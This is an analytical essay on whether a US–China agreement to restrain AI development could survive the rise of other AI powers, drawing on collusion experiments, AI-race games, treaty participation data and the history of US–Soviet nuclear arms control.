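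The public record best supports the first explanation, at least for the United States. If fear of cheating were the main obstacle, the governments would probably be arguing about how to verify a limit, but neither has publicly proposed one. This is limited evidence, because fear of cheating can itself keep governments from proposing limits, as Fearon warned, and these two could be discussing limits in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

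## What experiments and treaty data show about the number of parties

The 2026 talks are a single, recent case. Laboratory experiments and treaty statistics provide many more cases for testing whether smaller groups restrain themselves more.

### Sellers in a laboratory market

Economists have studied how the number of parties affects cooperation mainly through games in which participants play rival sellers. Each seller decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. They all earn more if everyone holds back, but each could earn still more by producing extra while the others hold back. When sellers hold back without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. It harms customers, but the sellers face much the same problem as rival states that would both gain from restraint.

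*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) compared markets with two to five sellers. Pairs colluded to some extent, while groups of three tended to produce the equilibrium amount for sellers who do not collude. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that much.

Later work supports this pattern. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the results of earlier experiments and ran two of their own with 368 participants. Sellers colluded less in groups of three than in pairs, and less still in groups of four. More practice doesn't seem to remove the difference. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let sellers play for 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

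Martinez-Martinez and Normann distinguish two ways extra players could hurt cooperation. The payoffs may make cooperation harder to sustain, or cooperation may remain sustainable but become riskier to try, because any one of the other players might not cooperate.

Payoffs appear to explain much of the effect in these markets, because adding sellers in the usual design also changes what each can gain. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, calculate that a seller's gain from collusion is 0.89 times its gain from cheating with two sellers, but only 0.64 times with four. Under a trigger strategy, sustaining collusion would therefore require a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.53 with two sellers and 0.61 with four.

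Hanaki and Masiliūnas ran 20-round market games with 360 participants. With the usual payoffs, pairs of sellers colluded more than groups of four. In other sessions, each seller's profit depended on its rivals' average output instead of their total output, which kept the incentives the same for two, three and four sellers. In these sessions, the number of sellers had no effect on average output. Individual choices still varied more in smaller markets, so pairs more often made both collusive and fiercely competitive choices.

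Whether a third AI power would make cooperation harder therefore depends partly on how it would change the payoffs. In the coalition model with equal countries, for example, the δ that a trigger strategy requires is the same however many countries there are.

Unlike sellers in many of these experiments, governments can also talk to each other. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that talking raised profits whatever the number of sellers, although the gain did not steadily grow or shrink as the number of sellers increased.

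A market with two sellers resembles a world with only two AI powers. But lesser AI powers could expand while the United States and China held back, and comparing two-seller markets with four-seller markets doesn't show whether two sellers would keep holding back while two others expanded.

### A direct test of Barrett's predictions

Barrett's model of all-or-nothing restraint predicts that more countries will cooperate when restraint requires a greater sacrifice, and that the number cooperating does not depend on group size. Helland and Hovi tested both predictions in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) with 40 students in Oslo, who played in groups of five one day and ten the next.

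In each round, every student received 6, 12 or 21 units of money and either kept or contributed all of it. Each contribution paid 3 units to every member of the group, including the contributor. The game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. In later sessions, Helland and Hovi explained the Getting Even strategy and randomly named as many "signatories" as Barrett's model predicted would contribute.

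| Group size | Cost of contributing | Predicted share who contribute | Actual share before the explanation | Actual share after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 60% | 43% | 54% |
| 5 | 12 | 100% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 12 | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 21 | 70% | 23% | 24% |

Contributions fell as the cost rose, which contradicts the first prediction. The second prediction, that the number of contributors would not depend on group size, also failed. It implied that the share of members who contributed would halve in the larger groups, but that share stayed about the same when the cost was 6 and nearly doubled when the cost was 12.

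The larger groups had more to gain, though. With a cost of 12, full cooperation would raise each student's income from 12 to 15 in a group of five, but from 12 to 30 in a group of ten. The experiment therefore doesn't show that size itself encourages cooperation. In an earlier experiment by Isaac and Walker (1988), which Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe, contributions fell when groups grew from four members to ten. That effect disappeared when each contribution brought every member the same return in both group sizes.

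The results also call for caution because the sample was small and different students played in the small and large groups. Students who said they had given more weight to the climate contributed much more, although nothing they did in the game could affect it. Barrett's model would require players to play only for the money, and many of these students evidently did not. The results are still strong evidence against the prediction about cost, which failed in groups of both sizes even after the students had learned the strategy. But no student played in a group of two, so the experiment didn't test Barrett's claim that two players differ fundamentally from three.

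Small groups may have a clearer advantage when the least careful member determines the result for everyone. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite Van Huyck and colleagues (1990), who studied a game in which payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group and found that smaller groups were better at reaching the outcome that was best for all. A ban on a dangerous AI capability could pose a similar problem.

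### Games about an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. The winner, or each tied player, then risked losing everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

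In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 each. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect 61, 27 or 7, depending on the maximum risk. But a player who made one unsafe choice while the other made none would win the whole prize, and could expect about 99 even with a maximum risk of 90%. Mutual safety could therefore be hard to maintain even when it was much better for both players than mutual recklessness.

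Many players chose unsafe development even at the highest maximum risk, 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

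These patterns are associations from an analysis the researchers had not planned. They fit the assumption in repeated-game models that players answer restraint with restraint and racing with racing. But the players could not negotiate an agreement, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both sides.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) extended the two-company game to three, four and five companies. They had two small OpenAI language models each play against copies of itself.

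| Companies | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model took steadily more risks as the number of companies grew. In separate races between two companies, the averages were about 14% and 55%, so GPT-5.4-nano took many more risks when it had at least two rivals. However, the comparison was not matched, because the larger races had longer prompts and different payoffs. When every company played safe, each earned 1 per round in a race between two but lost 0.2 in a race among five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. Pham and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to the number of companies.

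Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how states behave, because the models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Describing a company's executive as very willing rather than very unwilling to take risks raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how often they made unsafe choices.

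The models may also have misunderstood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Governments have their own interests and institutions, so a model's choices in a short game are weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would respond to a third competitor.

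### Which treaties attract members

Treaty data at least concern the decisions of actual governments. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined 211 global environmental treaties and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. It estimated how each design feature was related to that number, allowing for the treaty's age, subject and other features.

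| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| A way to settle disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

The result for numerical targets fits the tradeoff between breadth and depth. But the estimates imply that a treaty with both targets and assistance for all members would have about a quarter more ratifications than one with neither. This is consistent with the role of side payments in the coalition model.

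Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to water down a treaty to attract members. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because these features are poor measures of depth. A numerical target may require no more than countries would have done anyway. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that many monitoring and enforcement provisions may have little effect in practice, which would explain why such provisions don't deter countries from joining. Counting ratifications also gives a tiny country as much weight as a superpower.

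### What happened as the trade system grew

Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) measured depth more directly in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*. They estimated how much membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its 1995 replacement, the World Trade Organization (WTO), increased trade between members from 1948 to 2012.

When the GATT had ten members, it raised trade between them by about 20%. By the mid-1960s, when it had about 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The WTO raised trade by about 48% when it had 98 members, but by 2005 it had about 148 and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Smaller trade agreements, many of them between two countries or within one region, raised trade by about 51%.

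The WTO finding held up under other statistical methods, but the GATT finding was less consistent. Under one method, the GATT had no significant effect at any size, and under another, its effect shrank but never disappeared.

Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which let any member block new rules. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could even block the ruling against it. Downs and colleagues advise starting with a few keen states and making the founders' standard hard to change, but a veto that stops later members from weakening the standard also lets them block attempts to raise it.

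But the size of the members may have mattered as much as their number. The United States, a founding member, repeatedly blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which had only one judge left by December 2019. Large powers also helped deepen the system when it already had many members. The talks that created the WTO ended only after the United States and the European Community used their power to force an agreement.

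The effect of membership growth is also hard to separate from the effect of time. The GATT gained members almost every year, so anything else that gradually weakened its influence could look like an effect of size. Early members could start with the easiest tariff cuts.

The tradeoff between depth and number of members is harder to find in comparisons of different agreements at their founding. Bearce and colleagues note that the few such studies give it little support, and one of their own earlier papers found that agreements with more members tended to be deeper on paper.

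### Why treaty data cannot settle the question

Treaty data can hide a tradeoff between specific targets and wide membership, because governments choose which treaties include targets. Suppose there are 20 easy problems on which 150 countries would accept specific targets, and 20 hard ones on which only 30 would. Negotiators include targets in the treaties on the easy problems, but write vague treaties on the hard ones, which 120 countries each ratify. A researcher would find that treaties with targets had 25% more members, even though adding targets to any of the vague treaties would have cut its membership from 120 to 30.

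Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries, and they cannot rule out that governments keep the hardest problems off the agenda. Assistance may look more effective than it is, because negotiators are more likely to offer it in treaties that need many developing countries to join.

The data also contain little that resembles an AI agreement between the United States and China. All the environmental treaties were open to every country, and the GATT never had fewer than ten members. Some of the smaller trade agreements had only two members, but a country whose partner breaks a trade agreement can usually respond with tariffs, while a country that loses a decisive lead in AI may have no effective response. The closest precedents are the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but there are too few of them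 for a statistical study.

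## What happened to two-power arms control when other states grew stronger

For more than half a century, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear forces by agreement. Nobody could force either rival to keep its word, as would also be true of an AI agreement between the United States and China. The nuclear agreements varied greatly in how deeply they restrained the two sides, and other states' weapons helped end some of them.

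### The same two powers, at very different depths

Most details in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022), a guide for American legislators. A launcher is a missile silo or a submarine's launch tube.

| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked | Other states | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based launchers; up to 710 and 950 on submarines | Satellites and other remote sensing | No limits on Britain, France or China | Five-year term, which both sides continued to observe while negotiating SALT II |
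| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | 200 missile-defence interceptors each, later 100 | Satellites and other remote sensing | The United States came to fear missiles from North Korea and Iraq | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, data exchange and, until 2001, on-site inspection | China and others could build the missiles that the two powers had given up | Russia violated it and the United States withdrew in 2019 |
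| START (1991) | 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data exchange and on-site inspection | Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons on their soil | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data exchange and on-site inspection | China expanded its arsenal outside the treaty | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |

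SALT I was shallow. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that it limited launchers but not warheads or bombers, so both sides could enlarge their forces by putting several warheads on each missile. According to American briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers anyway, and new multiple-warhead missiles would increase its Minuteman warheads from about 1,100 to 2,100. The notes present the launcher freeze as a limit on Soviet growth, but concede that the Soviets may not have intended to build more either.

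The ABM Treaty, by contrast, became deeper over time although its limits hardly changed. It constrained the United States little in the 1970s, when the Americans closed their only permitted site soon after opening it because it wasn't worth the expense. By the late 1990s Washington wanted a nationwide defence, which the treaty prohibited. Keeping the treaty now meant giving up that defence, and the United States soon left.

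The INF Treaty was the deepest of these agreements. It was the first to abolish a type of weapon that both powers had deployed and considered vital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The negotiations also show that the number of parties explains little about whether states reach agreement. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive in 1983. In June 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev essentially accepted Reagan's proposal. The parties were the same in 1981 and 1987, but by 1987 the Soviet Union had a new leader and more to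 gain from a ban, because American missiles were already in Europe.

Even this treaty restrained the two powers less than the abolition of a whole class of missiles suggests. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and former secretary of state Henry Kissinger told the Senate that other Soviet missiles and planes could take over the missions of the destroyed missiles.

START halved the number of warheads that Moscow could keep on its heaviest missiles. Because the treaty did not count some weapons on bombers, each side could still deploy 8,000 or 9,000 warheads. START II, signed in 1993, would have lowered the limit to between 3,000 and 3,500, but it never came into force.

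The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a still lower limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. Yet it was much shallower than START, since it had no inspections, didn't define which warheads counted, and required cuts from the United States that President George W. Bush had already decided to make. New START restored inspections but required only modest reductions.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that the Cold War agreements "rarely forced" either side to change its planned forces significantly. Having two parties made deep agreements possible, but whether the powers reached one depended more on their leaders, their relations with each other and the weapons each wanted to build.

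### How weaker states helped end the ABM Treaty

A third state can upset an agreement between two leading powers without catching up with them. In 1998 a commission set up by Congress raised concerns about the spread of long-range missiles, and North Korea tested a three-stage missile a month later. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue state missile attacks". *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, names North Korea and Iraq as examples of the states American politicians had in mind.

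These states may have been partly a convenient justification. The United States was already dissatisfied with the treaty before North Korea became a threat, since Reagan had wanted a defence against a massive Soviet attack in the 1980s. But it did not withdraw until it could point to enemies that the treaty did not bind.

President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, according to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which seemed unlikely to come into force anyway. The longer-term damage may have been greater. As the United States placed defences in Europe against Iranian missiles, Russia refused to discuss further cuts in its offensive weapons until Washington limited those defences. Countries with few or no nuclear weapons thus made it harder for the two largest nuclear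 powers to agree on deeper restraint.

### Whether China or Russia ended the INF Treaty

China was too weak militarily for the two superpowers to consider including it when they negotiated the INF Treaty, according to The National Interest's *China And Russia Forced Donald Trump To Leave The INF Treaty*. Over the next three decades, China built many missiles of the type the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. When President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, he cited both China's absence from the treaty and Russia's violation of it.

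Some commentators thought China was the real reason the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty. The South China Morning Post's *The US breaks free of its nuclear treaty with Russia* argued that Washington's main target was Beijing. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, critics of the withdrawal pointed out that the United States could already reach targets in Asia with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed.

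Russia's violation was probably the larger cause. In 2014, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. After a review in 2017, the Trump administration still supported the treaty and promised to drop its countermeasures if Russia returned to compliance. Even after Trump announced that the United States would leave, his secretary of state gave Russia 60 days to comply before starting the formal withdrawal. China had been free to build the missiles the treaty banned since 1987, and the United States had stayed in the treaty anyway.

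The two causes also reinforced each other. Once Russia had deployed its new missile, the United States was the only one of the three powers still giving up land-based missiles of this range. As China's arsenal grew, the United States had more to lose by continuing to wait for Russia to comply.

Russia's concern about third states may also have contributed to the violation. In 2007 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty "to counter Iran, Pakistan, and China". Other Russian officials blamed NATO's expansion and its missile defences, so concern about these neighbours was at most one of several motives.

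In 2007 Russia proposed opening the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to every state with the missiles it banned. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. Those states would have had to give up useful weapons and would have gained little beyond the restraint that the two powers already exercised.

### How the last treaty expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. Putin had suspended Russia's participation three years earlier over Western military support for Ukraine, without withdrawing from the treaty, according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026). UNB reported that he argued Russia could not accept American inspections while the West sought its defeat. This is the security risk of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia still promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits.

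In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides informally keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump at first called it a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press report *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (PBS News, 2026).

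Under the informal arrangement, Russia makes its restraint depend on American restraint, which resembles the simplest strategy in the repeated-game models. But each side now knows less about what the other is doing. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, note that the treaty's official data on deployed weapons are no longer available. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, thinks limits without inspections would be largely symbolic, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*.

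### Why China stayed out

Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other but remains much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The table shows warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026. The American figure and the last row are calculated from SIPRI's totals.

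| Country | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 |
| United States | About 3,700 |
| China | About 620 |
| The other six nuclear powers together | About 1,000 |

China has never joined an agreement to limit strategic nuclear arms, NTI notes. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador said it would not join negotiations at this stage, because the United States and Russia had a special responsibility to cut first. The coalition model would predict this refusal. If weight is measured in warheads, China would hold 7% of the weight in a three-power agreement, far below the third it would need to join without payment. It can benefit from restraint between the other two while continuing to build its own arsenal.

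Washington objects that a two-power limit protects it less as China's arsenal grows. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have deployed up to 34. If China has 34, the US limit would equal 98% of the combined Russian and Chinese total, but if China deployed 1,000, it would equal 61%. This difference matters most to a government that thinks it must match both rivals at once, and less to one that only needs enough surviving weapons to retaliate.

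Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) warned before New START expired that making China's participation a precondition for progress risked leaving no limits at all. But China was not the only obstacle. American officials also complained that the treaty did not cover Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons, and Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China. His government could have accepted Putin's one-year offer at little risk from China, which would have remained far behind throughout that year. Its refusal looks more like holding out for better terms, as states do in Fearon's account.

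On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They announced no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that China would stop its build-up only if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 warheads, a cut he called hard to make. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. This omission could be a small opening, but it is weak evidence of a new policy.

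Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. The freeze would limit China's forces immediately without requiring China to accept the same ceiling as the United States and Russia.

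### When the superpowers drew others in

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 among themselves, then opened it to all countries. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the powers could detect them without sending inspectors. It allowed underground tests, which both superpowers continued for decades. Over a hundred countries joined, most of which had no nuclear weapons.

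France and China wanted to test, so they stayed out. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980, while France continued its own until 1974. Their tests spread radioactive fallout and showed that the treaty could not stop a determined newcomer. The treaty survived their absence partly because it required little of the superpowers, which did not return to atmospheric testing because they could still develop weapons underground.

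The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much more of most countries. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared matching drafts and then negotiated changes with other governments. States that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament in good faith. All other members had to give up nuclear weapons and accept international inspections of their nuclear facilities. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that their neighbours would face the same restrictions.

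The founders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not use the strategy of sequential admission that Downs and colleagues recommend, in which newcomers must meet the founders' own standard. The treaty is closer to Gilligan's model, in which members accept different obligations. France and China joined in 1992 on the favourable terms reserved for the five early nuclear powers, but India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could have joined only by disarming.

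India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four are now among the world's nine nuclear-armed states. The treaty survived because almost every other country stayed in, but it left out several of the states whose restraint mattered most to their neighbours. Two of them, India and Pakistan, fought a brief armed conflict in May 2025.

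The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms have also caused lasting resentment. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says its central bargain is that other states do without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. An AI agreement that let two superpowers keep advanced systems but denied them to everyone else could cause the same resentment, especially if the superpowers never reduced their privileges.

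Payment worked when the Soviet Union broke up. About 30% of the strategic weapons covered by START were then in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, although Moscow kept control over their use. Russia refused to bring the treaty into force until all three joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Ukraine held out for compensation and security assurances before agreeing to join in November 1994. All the warheads went back to Russia.

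A two-power treaty thus survived growing to five parties, partly because the United States and Russia cooperated and partly because the new states did not control the weapons. But Russia annexed Crimea 20 years later and then launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If the superpowers asked a lesser AI power to give up an important capability, it might now want something harder to take back than an assurance.

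### How well the comparison fits AI

The United States and Russia still hold about 83% of the world's usable nuclear warheads, close to the 88% of compute that the United States and China would hold before an agreement under Plan A. That concentration didn't keep a third country from becoming an obstacle to arms control between the two powers. AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how quickly others could catch up and how hard it is to see what they have.

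China has had nuclear weapons for more than 60 years. It would still need about 32 years to match today's American stockpile, even if it added 95 warheads a year, the rate that would take it from 620 to 1,000 in four years. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about one year to reach the American frontier in AI if the United States stopped. A country that can design a bomb still has to produce the nuclear material for each one, whereas a country can use published algorithms and copy openly released models at almost no cost.

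Chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material, since inspectors could count them. But better algorithms can produce more capable AI with the same chips, so a limit on chips restrains AI less reliably than a limit on nuclear material restrains a weapons programme.

Counting was not always enough to verify nuclear treaties either. The United States saw Russia testing a cruise missile in 2008, but the missile could have been meant for ships or aircraft, which the INF Treaty allowed. American officials needed several more years to establish that Russia meant to launch it from the ground. They first raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, and Russia deployed the missile around the end of 2016. Inspectors could likewise find it hard to tell whether a data centre is being used for something an AI agreement allows.

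The United States could tolerate that delay. Its defence secretary, James Mattis, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", and both countries could still destroy each other with other weapons. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly resumed AI development could overtake a paused leader within 12 months. The INF Treaty lasted 11 years after the first suspicious test, but an AI agreement might fail within a year if cheating went undetected.

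The comparison with nuclear arms control may be too pessimistic about third countries. China was a rival of both nuclear superpowers for much of the Cold War, and neither could easily cut off its weapons programme. Many lesser AI powers are American partners, and most depend on a few suppliers for chips, so the United States and China may have more influence over them. This might not reassure Beijing, which could treat advanced AI in allied countries as part of the American total, just as Moscow long demanded that negotiators count British and French missiles with American ones.
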